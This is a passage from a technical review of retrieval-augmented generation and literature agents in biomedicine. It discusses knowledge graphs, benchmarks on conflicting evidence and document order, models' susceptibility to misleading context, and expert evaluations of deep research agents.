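The limit matters because the number of paths grows quickly with each step. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) used a version of PrimeKG with about 129,000 entities and 8.1 million relations, or roughly 63 relations per entity. Two steps from an average entity would give about 4,000 paths (63 × 63), and most of the paper's tests kept at most 100 for each starting entity.

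Graphs solve the problem that synonyms cause for plain text search. Some papers call the ACVR1 protein ALK2, but a graph lists both names under one entity. *Weaving Multi-Source Evidence for Biomedical Reasoning* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BioWeave, a system that combines graph paths with documents and web pages. Removing the step that matches names to entities lowered its accuracy on open-ended questions from 51.3% to 31.5%.

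Graphs also record the type and direction of each relation. A search for a drug and a disease matches passages that name both, whether the drug treats the disease or is dangerous for people who have it. A graph stores "treats" and "contraindicated in" as separate relations.

The main weakness of these graphs is that one missing link breaks a path. If a graph contains each link independently with probability *c*, a path of *k* links is complete with probability *cᵏ*, the same formula as for passages. A graph with 80% of the links would contain about 41% of four-link paths, and one with 30% would contain fewer than 1%. Real graphs do better than this because entities are often connected by several paths.

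Graphs also go out of date. PrimeKG came out in early 2023, and the FDA approved momelotinib that September, so the published graph cannot show the approval. Unless a graph stores the evidence for each link, a disputed link looks the same as an accepted one.

### BioMedHop

Tan and colleagues also built BioMedHop, a set of 10,045 test items drawn from two curated medical graphs, Monarch and SPOKE. The items are of four kinds:

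- 2,142 ask what two entities share, such as a gene linked to two diseases.
- 3,682 ask which disease fits three clues, such as a gene, a symptom and a drug.
- 2,653 describe a path of four links and ask for the disease in the middle.
- 1,568 ask how many diseases fit such a path.

The researchers kept the answer to each question the same and varied which sources the system could use. The table gives the average score with GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The rows with evidence are for BioWeave, which converts passages into the same form as graph facts, checks whether sources agree, and searches again when a link is missing.

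| Evidence available | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2 |
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | 20.9 |
| Documents only | 29.5 |
| Web only | 29.5 |
| Graph only | 31.7 |
| Documents and web | 33.6 |
| Graph and web | 53.3 |
| Graph and documents | 54.2 |
| All three | 59.5 |

Adding the web to documents gained only four points, probably because both are text and fail on the same questions. Adding a graph to documents gained nearly 25, partly because the researchers wrote the test questions from paths in graphs, so the graph holds the structure of every answer. Questions that arise in actual research may not follow any path in a graph.

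The scores also depend heavily on the answer format. On the three-clue questions, BioWeave chose the right disease from a list of options 80.2% of the time but named it only 34.6% of the time without the list.

Tan and colleagues tested how BioWeave copes with an incomplete graph by deleting some or all of the graph's links. With every link gone, BioWeave still scored 48.5%. That set-up should be almost the same as the one that used only documents and the web, which scored 33.6%. Until someone explains the 15-point difference, the deletion test is poor evidence that the system tolerates missing links.

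The designs made different kinds of mistakes. A language model sorted the wrong answers into categories. Without sources, 48% of GPT-4-Turbo's errors were unsupported claims. With a simple document search, 38% were due to missing evidence, the largest group. With a simple graph search, 32% came from confusing entities and 25% from miscounting or counting duplicates. Two judge models agreed on the category only 59% to 64% of the time, so the shares are rough, but the differences between the designs are large.

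### Whether graphs beat plain search

Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet human-written questions about diseases, drugs and genes, and asked it for a ranked list of entities that answered each one. The corpus had one text description for each entity in PrimeKG. The table shows how often the first entity was right and what share of all the right entities appeared in the first 20.

| Set-up | First entity right (%) | Right entities listed (%) |
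|---|---|---|
| One search of the descriptions | 61 | 61 |
| One search, with each entity's direct relations written into its description | 70 | 67 |
| Graph paths only | 14 | 15 |
| One search plus PrimeKG paths | 64 | 64 |
| One search plus a graph that software extracted from the descriptions | 56 | 56 |
| Agent that searches the descriptions | 69 | 77 |
| Agent that searches the descriptions and PrimeKG | 61 | 71 |

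Adding the graph to one search helped slightly, but writing the same relations into the text worked better. Giving the agent access to the graph made its results worse. The scores are consistent with a test of 109 questions, so the gap between 70% and 64% would be six questions and could be chance. The graph on its own did far too badly for chance to explain. Many questions describe an entity by its properties without naming it, so a graph search has no good starting point.

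The plain text version succeeds because one document can hold all the evidence a question needs. In the researchers' example, the expanded description of the gene RDH5 lists the drugs that act on it, including vitamin A, and the diseases linked to it, including the eye disease fundus albipunctatus. That description is enough for a question that goes from the disease to a gene to a drug. The description of ACVR1 would likewise include both FOP and momelotinib if the graph contained both links. This approach would not work for the four-link paths in BioMedHop, which is one reason the two studies reach different conclusions about graphs.

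Someone still has to build and maintain the graph that supplies the relations. When software extracted a graph from the descriptions, results were worse than with no graph.

### Evidence the agent never asked for

An agent may miss a passage it needs because the retriever cannot find it or because the agent never sends a query that would. The search record looks the same in both cases. Wei and colleagues separated the two causes by changing how the agent kept track of its work while keeping the retriever the same.

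One question asks whom the publisher of *The North Star*, an antislavery newspaper, married. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but the agent came across William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and spent its remaining searches looking for Nell's wife.

The researchers gave the agent a list of unresolved sub-questions. The agent could not drop one without a reason, and it kept searching until none was open or its budget ran out. With the list, the number of wrong answers for which the agent lacked a necessary passage fell from 382 to 234. The retriever hadn't changed, so the earlier version could have found any passage that only the new version found.

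Accuracy rose much less, from 44.9% to 50.2%. With a different retriever, missing-passage errors fell from 383 to 274, but accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 42.8%. Many questions went from one kind of failure to another. With the first retriever, abstentions rose from 36 to 70, and errors in which the agent had every passage or declared a sub-question settled too early rose from 52 to 138. Some of that last increase is an artefact. Only the version with the list records when the agent considers a sub-question settled, so the ordinary agent's premature answers mostly count as missing evidence.

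All of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, on general-knowledge questions. A stronger model might judge better whether its evidence is sufficient.

### Evidence in plain view

The formula for finding passages leaves out whether the model uses them. If it uses each passage it receives with probability *u*, then under the same assumption of independence the chance of completing the chain is

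$$P(\text{chain complete})=(r\,u)^n$$

With *r* and *u* both at 0.9, a chain of three facts succeeds only 53% of the time.

Chen and colleagues measured something close to *u*. In one of their graph set-ups, the model named 136 of the 237 correct answer entities in its input. It named 85% of the correct entities in the first tenth of the text but only 26% of those between 30% and 40% of the way through. Position may not be the only cause, because the system put the best-matching documents first and the later entities were probably less obvious answers.

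Some of the omissions were reasonable. One question asked for "an investigational" drug of a certain class for high blood pressure. All 14 accepted answers were in the input, but the model named one, as most people would. Another question described swollen gums and asked which disease could be responsible. The search had found 18 of the 21 accepted diseases, but the model listed four, mainly the familiar ones.

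Retrieving more evidence didn't solve the problem. When the agent sent several queries at once and the system filtered out repeated documents, the share of correct entities it retrieved rose from 84% to 94%, but the share of questions it got right on its first answer fell from 69% to 54%. The last step then used 219 documents on average. An agent that searched one query at a time, with the same filter, ended with 87 documents and was right 61% of the time.

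The wording of a question can therefore determine how much of the evidence reaches the reader. The researcher studying FOP wants every approved drug that blocks ACVR1. If she asks for "a drug", the model may name momelotinib and leave out pacritinib, another myelofibrosis drug that blocks the same protein, even if the input includes the passage about pacritinib.

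## Questions on which studies disagree

An agent can find every relevant paper and still have no clear answer because the papers disagree. Suppose one trial of the kidney patient's antibiotic found that half the usual dose cured as many infections as the full dose, while another found that the half dose failed more often. The right advice depends on why the trials differ and which deserves more weight.

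### Why studies disagree

Often both studies are right, but about different patients. The first trial may have enrolled people with moderate kidney failure and the second people on dialysis. The trials may also have given the drug at different intervals or used different endpoints (the outcomes a trial counts), such as survival in one and fever after three days in the other. Study design can also explain the disagreement. If researchers compare doses using past hospital records, the lower dose may look worse only because doctors gave it to sicker patients, a problem that assigning doses at random avoids.

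*BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve sources of disagreement between studies, including geography, laboratory method and bacterial strain. In its example, a laboratory cut-off for colistin, a last-resort antibiotic, correctly identifies treatable bacteria in Greek intensive care units but misclassifies 30% of resistant bacteria in a Thai study. Both findings can be correct in their own settings.

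Studies can also disagree by chance alone. If a drug works and each of two trials has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, the probability that exactly one detects it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so nearly a third of such pairs would seem to conflict.

Evidence-based medicine deals with disagreement by ranking evidence. GRADE, a widely used system, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start high and observational studies start low, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, small numbers or inconsistent results. A high rating does not guarantee truth. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) includes claims about 395 standard medical practices, each later overturned by a randomised trial.

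Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims, and their grades were no better than chance. But the test was harsh, and a doctor would probably have struggled too, because the models saw only the claims, most of which came from single trials that a program had ranked for risk of bias.

### Four states of the evidence

In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the abstracts they are given disagree. They used 3,602 questions, each with a fixed set of two to four PubMed abstracts, so a poor search could not affect the results. The questions fall into four states.

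| State | Questions | Example | What the abstracts report | Answer that earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 1,440 | How is the drug interferon associated with leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells? | Interferon is linked to leukopenia, and adding matrine, a plant compound, lowers the risk | Combine the findings |
| Apparent conflict | 901 | How does oxidised LDL, a damaged cholesterol particle, affect the release of cytochrome c, a protein involved in cell death? | Release increases in muscle cells from the human aorta, but a study of monocytic (immune) cells describes reduced movement of the protein | Give the finding for the cell type in question |
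| Substantive conflict | 780 | What is the relationship between ANP, a heart hormone, and renin, a kidney enzyme? | Some rat studies report that ANP stimulates renin, others that it inhibits it | Choose one conclusion (here, inhibition) and mention the opposing findings as limitations |
| Insufficient evidence | 481 | How does sodium affect the hormone prolactin? | The studies measured the effect of prolactin on sodium | State that the abstracts do not answer the question |

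A conflict is apparent if the conditions that the studies report explain why the findings differ, and substantive if they don't.

The researchers began with pairs of entities, such as a drug and a disease, for which a knowledge graph recorded both positive and negative links. A language-model agent then sorted the questions into the four states and proposed a reference answer to each. Two expert reviewers checked 5,000 of these, and the researchers kept only those for which both approved the state, the answer and its support in the abstracts. A language model then filtered the remaining questions, leaving 3,602.

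Eight models did three tasks:

1. Name the state of the evidence.
2. Answer from the abstracts in the way the state calls for. A judge model checked, among other things, whether the abstracts supported the claims and whether the answer contradicted itself.
3. Reach the same main conclusion as the reference answer, which the models did not see. The judge model made this comparison too.

For the second and third tasks, each model answered every question twice, once with only the abstracts and once after learning the state and the rule for handling it.

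### What the models did

Models often underestimated how much studies conflicted. On average they recognised 80.5% of compatible sets but only 50.6% of substantive conflicts, and they labelled 34.9% of substantive conflicts as only apparent. A researcher who relied on that label would think the studies had examined different conditions when they actually contradicted each other. The models also labelled 29.7% of apparent conflicts as compatible. The best model, GPT-6.1 Terra, classified 79% of all questions correctly, and the worst, Gemma-3-27B, classified 50% correctly.

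The next table shows how often each model's conclusion agreed with the reference after it had learned the state, in percent.

| Model | Compatible | Apparent | Substantive | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.7 | 82.1 | 12.3 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.3 | 77.3 | 4.1 | 99.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.7 | 72.5 | 7.4 | 57.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 85.6 | 80.8 | 10.6 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.9 | 91.6 | 9.6 | 99.8 |
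| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 95.1 | 93.0 | 13.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96.4 | 92.6 | 19.1 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.3 | 93.0 | 33.9 | 99.8 |

The last four models, which the researchers accessed through their makers' online services, agreed with the reference more than 90% of the time on the three easier states. None of the eight models agreed with it more than 34% of the time on substantive conflicts. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained on medical text, did slightly better than Gemma on conflicts but fell well short of the best general models.

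The scores on apparent conflicts overstate how well the models would do in practice, because the researchers wrote the deciding condition into the question. The models had to say, for example, what oxidised LDL does in muscle cells from the human aorta, not what it does in general. A doctor who asked the general question would need the model to notice that the cell type matters, and in the first task the models recognised an apparent conflict less than half the time.

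Learning the state barely helped with substantive conflicts, where average agreement with the reference rose from 12.9% to 13.8%. The share of answers that passed every check on the second task rose more, from 5.0% to 15.1%, but fewer answers stayed within what the abstracts supported (71.4%, down from 75.2%) or remained consistent throughout (61.2%, down from 67.2%). Some models that tried to commit to a conclusion gave a reason the abstracts did not contain, or took back the conclusion when listing its limitations.

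A judge model then sorted the 5,376 answers on substantive conflicts that did not match the reference. In 69.16% of them, the answering model had not settled on a main conclusion. In 15.16% it had chosen a different conclusion that one of the abstracts supported, and in 1.49% it had misread the evidence. Qwen3.6-35B did not settle on a conclusion in 89% of its misses, whereas Gemini 3.6 Flash did not settle on one in 32% and chose a different supported conclusion in 42%.

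These results may understate what current systems can do. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in GPT-6.1 Terra and the Qwen models and set it to the minimum in Gemini, though extra reasoning might have helped the models weigh studies. The prompt also told models not to use "quality rankings", which a model could take as a ban on preferring a randomised trial. When Zhang and colleagues tested a clearer wording on 100 questions, agreement rose only from 6 to 9, but they tested it only on Qwen3.6-35B, the model least likely to choose.

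### Whether hedging is a mistake

Under the scoring rules, declining to choose on a substantive conflict counts as a failure "even if scientifically defensible". One could object that the abstracts, by definition, leave these questions unreconciled. An answer that declines to choose could pass *DRAGged into Conflicts*, a Google benchmark by Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025). There, when research findings conflict, as on whether fasting helps people with diabetes, a good answer describes the debate and summarises both sides neutrally.

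The argument for choosing a side is that a doctor has to treat the patient one way or another. If one finding comes from a randomised trial and the other from a preliminary study, an answer that lists them side by side leaves out the most useful fact about them, which is that the trial is stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe a question of this kind where models often mentioned the trial only among the limitations. Of the substantive conflicts, they kept only those in which reviewers thought one conclusion was clearly better supported. Their rule allows a model to report the disagreement, as long as it says which side has the stronger evidence.

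The weak point is how the researchers arrived at the reference conclusions. A formula proposed them before the reviewers saw them. It gave each abstract a starting strength, about 0.65 for original research and 0.62 for a review, and added up the strengths of the abstracts for and against a conclusion. If the difference *z* is positive, the strength of the conclusion is

$$T=0.5+0.5\cdot\frac{z^2}{1+z^2}$$

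With two original studies for a conclusion and one against, *z* is 0.65 and *T* is about 0.65, while the opposite conclusion gets about 0.35. Leaving aside links between the abstracts, the formula favours the side with more papers, although under the rules given to the models, the number of studies was not a good enough reason to choose a side. The reviewers could reject a proposed answer, and they agreed with each other about 88% of the time on each check, but approving a proposed answer is easier than reaching the same answer independently.

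In one published case, the question was how a variant of the gene MTHFR relates to the risk of colorectal cancer. The reference answer was increased risk, but Gemini 3.6 Flash answered reduced risk and cited a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) from the abstracts it had received. Meta-analyses usually rank above single studies as evidence, so it is hard to call that answer a plain mistake.

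Across all eight models, 862 answers matched the reference and 815 gave another conclusion that an abstract supported, so when the models chose a supported conclusion, they agreed with the reviewers only about half the time. Either the models weigh evidence little better than a coin toss, or many of the reference conclusions are debatable. The researchers acknowledge that other conclusions can have partial support.

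The benchmark is good evidence that models seldom say which side is stronger, even when instructed to, but much weaker evidence that they would be wrong if they did. A researcher asking a question like the one about ANP and renin, which has rat studies on both sides, might reasonably prefer to hear that the matter is unsettled. The kidney patient's doctor, choosing between two doses, would be better served by a recommendation that includes its reasons and the opposing trial.

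### The order of the documents

When documents disagree, the order in which a model reads them can determine its answer. Much of the medical evidence comes from HealthContradict, a set of 920 yes/no health questions, each paired with two web pages that give opposite answers. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, tested small open models and two from OpenAI. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave the same questions to six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

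| Documents supplied | Six open models, average | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 77.5 |
| Correct page only | 91.6 | 97.5 |
| Wrong page only | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5 | 94.5 |
| Both, wrong page first | 71.4 | 81.1 |

Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the open models' answers. When Han and colleagues asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes with the correct page first and no with the wrong page first, giving each answer a probability of nearly 100%. A doctor who saw only one of these answers would have no sign that the other order produced the opposite answer.

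The effect varies by model. Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the six, lost only 2.1 points when the wrong page came first, which could be chance, and a few of the small models in the original HealthContradict study did slightly better with the correct page second. The 920 items also cover only 81 different questions, so they provide much less independent evidence than 920 different questions would. The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so always answering "no" would have beaten the open models' average when the wrong page came first.

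Tests outside medicine suggest the same. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that models generally relied more on evidence that came first. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised documents about different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence on its answer.

Repetition can also sway a model's answer. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models web documents that opposed their initial answer to a controversial question. Paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, while different documents changed 63% to 68%. In medicine, several papers often report on the same trial, and a model could mistake them for independent confirmation. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document had most influenced its answer, it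 was right for only 26% of questions.

A RAG system usually orders passages by the retriever's ranking, so a small, weak study whose abstract uses the doctor's words may come before a large trial. Developers can check whether the order affects the answer by running each question twice, reversing the passages the second time. If the answer changes, the system should report the conflict instead of giving either answer.

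Han and colleagues tried another safeguard. They trained a small program to predict when a model is confidently wrong, and combined its estimate *r* with the model's confidence *c* in a score:

$$s=0.5\,c-0.5\,r$$

The system answers only the questions with the highest scores. When the wrong document came first and the system aimed to answer half of the questions, accuracy was 10.4 points higher than when it ranked questions by confidence alone. But Han and colleagues trained the program on examples with the same arrangement of documents as the test, and a system in real use would not know whether the wrong document came first.

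### When the text contradicts the model's memory

A single document can also conflict with what the model learned in training. An early test, *ClashEval* by Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), used 1,294 questions in six fields, including 249 about drug doses from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. The researchers altered the answer in the supplied text, multiplying doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, and compared each model's answers with and without the text.

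When GPT-4o had the right answer from memory and the text was wrong, it adopted the wrong answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. Both models kept a wrong answer from memory in only about 4% of cases where the text was right.

Models accepted small alterations more readily than absurd ones. GPT-4o, answering from memory, gave 20 mg as the highest daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the researchers' source gave 30 mg. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the correct text and to 45 mg when the text said 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the text said 300 mg. The errors that models accept are therefore the ones a doctor is also least likely to notice. Models were also more likely to follow the text when they had been less confident in their own answer, as *EXCISE* also found with misleading sentences in exam questions.

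Newer models resist misleading context better but still often follow it. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time when the sentence contained made-up clinical evidence for it, and 49% when the sentence simply asserted that it was correct. The assertion was far more persuasive when attributed to an authority than when attributed to a patient. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's responses did not mention the assertion, so a reader could not have known that it had influenced the answer.

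Some apparent deference to documents is reasonable. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in the trials behind Cochrane reviews with substitutes such as heroin or a bowling ball. Nine models mostly reported the benefit or harm in the altered trials as if the treatment were real. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, the swap raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. However, the questions were about what "these studies" had found, so a model that accurately reported an absurd result had answered the question. The models still seldom gave the warning that a doctor would expect.

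Small models also make the opposite mistake of keeping a wrong answer after reading a correct page. On HealthContradict, Llama-3.1-8B did this 66.5% of the time. Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model trained on medical text, did it 38.3% of the time, and wrong pages also misled it less often. A developer cannot fix both errors by telling a model to trust documents either more or less. The model has to judge which source is more reliable, which is hardest when the supplied document is false or retracted.

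### One view from memory

A closed-book model avoids errors caused by the order of documents or by a misleading page. On HealthContradict, the six open models did as well from memory as when given a correct and an incorrect page with the correct one first, and 11 points better than when the incorrect one came first. However, the benchmark's yes/no questions about common remedies favour answering from memory.

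A closed-book model usually gives only one view of a disputed question. Its training text may have included both sides of the ANP dispute, but its weights do not keep a list of which study found what. If the model answers that ANP inhibits renin, a researcher cannot tell whether every study agreed, most did, or the model learned one side better. Even a model that says the evidence is mixed cannot reliably point to the papers on each side. A system that searches can show her the opposing abstracts, even if it summarizes them badly.

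Memory also inherits publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than negative ones. *When More Evidence Hurts* (2026) tested systems on questions about whether treatments help, and attributes the competitive score of a model without retrieval to this bias. Searching the same literature does not remove it. If a treatment has no effect but 60% of the published studies report a benefit, a system that goes with the majority of the studies it reads will be wrong 60% of the time after one study, 68% after five and 85% after 25, assuming the studies are independent draws from that literature. Searching trial registries, where researchers record trials before they know the results, would at least show how many trials never reached a journal.

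## Agents that summarise medical research

To compare two doses of the kidney patient's antibiotic properly, a researcher would need every trial of those doses, not just the few abstracts a single search returns. The established method is a systematic review, in which a team fixes its question and inclusion rules in advance, searches several databases, reads every study that meets the rules and combines the results. Deep research agents now attempt a version of this in one run and write a cited report.

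### From a question to a report

These agents add several steps to the usual loop of searching and judging the results:

1. Plan, by splitting the question into smaller ones.
2. Search literature databases, trial registries or the web.
3. Screen the results, discarding studies of the wrong patients or treatment and studies too weak to trust.
4. Read the full text, because an abstract may leave out doses and side effects.
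5. Extract the facts, such as patient numbers, outcomes and the size of the effect.
6. Synthesise the studies into a conclusion, with a judgement of how certain it is.
7. Cite the source of each statement.

If the agent wrongly discards a trial in step 3, the finished report may give no sign of it.

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) introduced PaperQA2, an early literature agent from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation. The agent can search for papers, summarise relevant passages, follow citations to other papers and write a cited answer. FutureHouse also used it to write encyclopaedia-style articles (WikiCrow) and to look for claims that other papers contradict (ContraCrow). The word "superhuman" refers to tests in which PaperQA2 matched or beat experts at answering questions from the literature and wrote articles that were more accurate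 than Wikipedia's. These tasks were narrow, and none involved judging whether a treatment works.

*DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer agent from the US National Library of Medicine that makes the screening step explicit. Asked for the earliest signs of macular telangiectasia type 2, an eye disease, on scans, it works out which kinds of scan doctors use, then what each kind shows, and then which signs come first. At each step, it chooses among 13 tools, including PubMed abstracts, full-text articles, a trial registry, citation counts and the PrimeKG graph. It then screens the results for relevance, study quality and strength of evidence. GPT-4o plans and interprets, and Gemini 3 Pro writes the report. A program fetches each reference from its database, so the models cannot invent one.

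### What experts think of the reports

Eleven biomedical experts wrote 100 questions from their own research to test DeepER-Med. Each expert rated four answers to each of their own questions without knowing which system had produced them. The other three systems were OpenAI Deep Research, OpenEvidence and the deep search in Google's AI Mode, all as they were in December 2025.

| Number of the 100 questions on which experts rated | DeepER-Med | Best rival |
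|---|---|---|
| the answer highly accurate | 77 | 69 |
| the analysis of high quality | 67 | 47 |
| the references highly relevant | 81 | 59 |
| the answer the best, or joint best | 60 | 43 |

The evidence that DeepER-Med gives better references is stronger than the evidence that it gives better answers. If the ratings were independent samples, its eight-question lead in accuracy would be only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce, while its lead in references would be about 3.5. All eleven experts were co-authors of the paper, and only one rated each answer, so it is unknown whether a second would have agreed. The researchers had also rewritten every answer in DeepER-Med's format, which may have favoured it.

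The experts also criticised some answers for placing relevant studies side by side without working out how they were connected, and others for letting older, highly cited studies overshadow newer ones. An agent that uses citation counts to find good evidence is prone to the second problem, because new trials have had little time to collect citations.

The researchers also tested DeepER-Med on eight cancer cases from a hospital tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Three clinicians judged its conclusions consistent with the board's in seven cases. They found the evidence complete in only five, so in at least two cases the agent reached the board's conclusion without all the relevant studies. Eight cases, mostly of lung cancer, are too few to estimate how often it would mislead a doctor.

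*OpenScholar* (2024) compared an agent with people more directly. Sixteen scientists, in fields including computer science, physics and biomedicine, compared the agent's answers with 108 expert-written answers to questions about the literature. They preferred the agent's answers 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time, effectively a tie, when it used its own much smaller model.

These preferences are good evidence that the reports are useful and well organised, but weaker evidence that the conclusions are right, because a reader comparing two summaries can see which covers more but may not know which studies both missed.

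### Finding the papers

Questions whose answers appear in a single paper are the easiest to score. LitQA2 is a set of such questions from LAB-Bench, a collection of tests of practical biology research. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a language model for programming, tested several models on LitQA2 with and without PaperQA2 as a search tool. The tool raised scores dramatically, and LitQA2 was the only LAB-Bench task in the assessment on which the models did not fall short of human experts. But the testers had loaded the tool with all the papers that the questions came from, so the models searched a limited set that always included the right paper.

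An agent that has to find the paper for itself can also do well. *DeepEvidence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that searches biomedical databases and knowledge graphs. One part surveys widely, while another follows promising leads in depth, for example from one paper's references to the next. The agent answered 20 of 25 LitQA2 questions correctly, while Biomni, a general biomedical agent that used the same model, GPT-5, answered eight. With only 25 questions, the exact scores mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The researchers attribute it to Biomni's tendency to answer after only a few searches.

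DeepER-Med also did well when there was one known study to find. The researchers gave it 520 hypotheses taken from published studies, such as that extra copies of the gene MYC are associated with worse outcomes in a form of pancreatic cancer. It found 96.5% of the source studies and judged 91.3% of the hypotheses true. All the hypotheses appear to have been true, so the 91.3% figure doesn't show whether the agent could recognise a false one.

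A systematic review needs all the relevant studies, and finding them all is much harder. In another DeepEvidence test, agents received the question and inclusion rules of a published review and had to find newer trials that belonged in it. Each agent listed its 30 most plausible candidates.

| System | Reviews for which it found at least one missing trial (%) | Missing trials found (%) |
|---|---|---|
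| DeepEvidence | 90.0 | 44.1 |
| Biomni | 50.0 | 30.2 |
| ToolUniverse, another general agent | 15.0 | 5.1 |
| Language models with PubMed search | 10.0 | 2.7 |

The first column shows how often each agent correctly judged whether a review was out of date, and an agent that gets this right nine times in ten would be very useful. The test may have covered as few as 20 reviews, since all four rates are multiples of 5%. The second column shows that even the best agent missed more than half of the trials.

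The missing trials matter because reviewers usually combine results by weighting each trial by its precision. If trial *i* measured an effect *yᵢ* with standard error *sᵢ*, the simplest pooled estimate is

$$\hat{y}=\frac{\sum_i y_i/s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}}$$

Suppose four trials compare half the usual dose of an antibiotic with the full dose. The differences in cure rate (half dose minus full dose) are −1, 0, −6 and −9 percentage points, with standard errors of 2, 2, 2 and 3. The pooled difference is −3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.3 to −1.1, so the half dose cures fewer patients. An agent that found only the first two trials would get −0.5, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.3, and would report no clear difference, even though its arithmetic was correct and both its citations were genuine.

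*LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, tests more of the process. Its 168 LitQA3 questions still require a model to find a particular paper and read the full text, and other questions cover patents and clinical trials. Another set, on source quality, uses studies that expert reviewers excluded from a review because they were not appropriate evidence for its question. The model has to work out what is wrong with each study. An expert can answer from the research question and the study's design alone, so these questions test the screening step with little need for search.

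### Writing a reference text

A longer report gives an agent more chances to leave something out. In *MedProbeBench*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 17 systems to write entries on 50 kinds of tumour. They compared these entries with the World Health Organization's tumour classification books, which they treat as clinical guidelines. A program split the books' entries into 5,133 claims, and a judge model, GPT-4.1, checked how many of these each system covered. It also checked whether each cited source was about the same specific topic as the claim it was attached to.

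| System | Expert claims covered (%) | Cited claims with an on-topic source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-v1.5-pro (deep research agent) | 45.2 | 96.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 44.7 | 85.7 |
| o4-mini-deep-research (OpenAI) | 44.4 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 35.3 | 69.3 |
| Baichuan-M3-Plus with search | 28.3 | 97.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 18.9 | 47.5 |

Baichuan-M3-Plus had the best citations but covered barely more than a quarter of what the experts had written. Its near-perfect citation score also does not guarantee that the sources support its claims. TREC's experts found many references that were on topic but did not support the claim they were cited for.

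The overall score combined these measures with a general quality rating, and no system scored above 0.631 out of 1. Deep research agents took the top three places, but another deep research agent, Tongyi, came last.

Another part of the score measured whether systems found the same references as the books. It gave 60% of its weight to the share of the books' references that a system found, *R*, and 40% to the number of references it listed relative to the books, *Q*, capped at 1:

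$$S=0.6\,R+0.4\,Q$$

A system could therefore earn 0.4 by listing enough references, even if none of them matched. MiroThinker-v1.5-pro scored highest, at 0.496. Since *Q* cannot exceed 1 and *R* cannot exceed *Q*, it found between 16% and 50% of the books' references.

Systems covered claims about treatment least often, at 19.2% on average, compared with 28.8% for disease mechanisms. Liu and colleagues take this as a serious limit on clinical use. The result may have more to do with the books, which have 20 kinds of section, including diagnosis, imaging and prognosis, but none on treatment. Their treatment claims are probably incidental remarks that another expert might also have left out. More generally, a claim that a system did not cover is an omission relative to one text, not an error.

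### The Cochrane test

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested the step that matters most to a doctor, drawing the conclusion. Each system had to write a paragraph giving the findings and the strength of the evidence, whereas Wang and Chen's questions from Cochrane reviews needed only a "yes", "no" or "no evidence". GPT-5 turned each review's stated objectives into a question, and the reference answer was the reviewers' own conclusion. The benchmark has 9,214 questions and gains new ones every month. The main test used 268 reviews that Cochrane published after all the main models had finished training.

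#### Scoring a conclusion

A pipeline of language models split each conclusion into single facts. A judge model then labelled each fact in the system's conclusion as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. If *n* facts include *S* supported and *C* contradicted ones, and the system's conclusion covers *K* of the *m* facts in the reviewers' conclusion, then

$$P=\frac{S}{n}\left(1-\frac{C}{n}\right),\qquad R=\frac{K}{m},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

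Suppose a conclusion has 20 facts, of which 10 are supported and one is contradicted, and it covers 4 of the reviewers' 10 facts. Its precision *P* is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, its recall *R* is 0.4, and its *F₁* is 0.43.

The judge had only each review's abstract and plain-language summary, so a true statement that appeared only in the full review counted as unsupported. Two doctors who labelled a sample of facts agreed on 69% of the precision labels and 83% of the recall labels, and the judge's labels matched theirs about as often. The precision scores are therefore fairly noisy.

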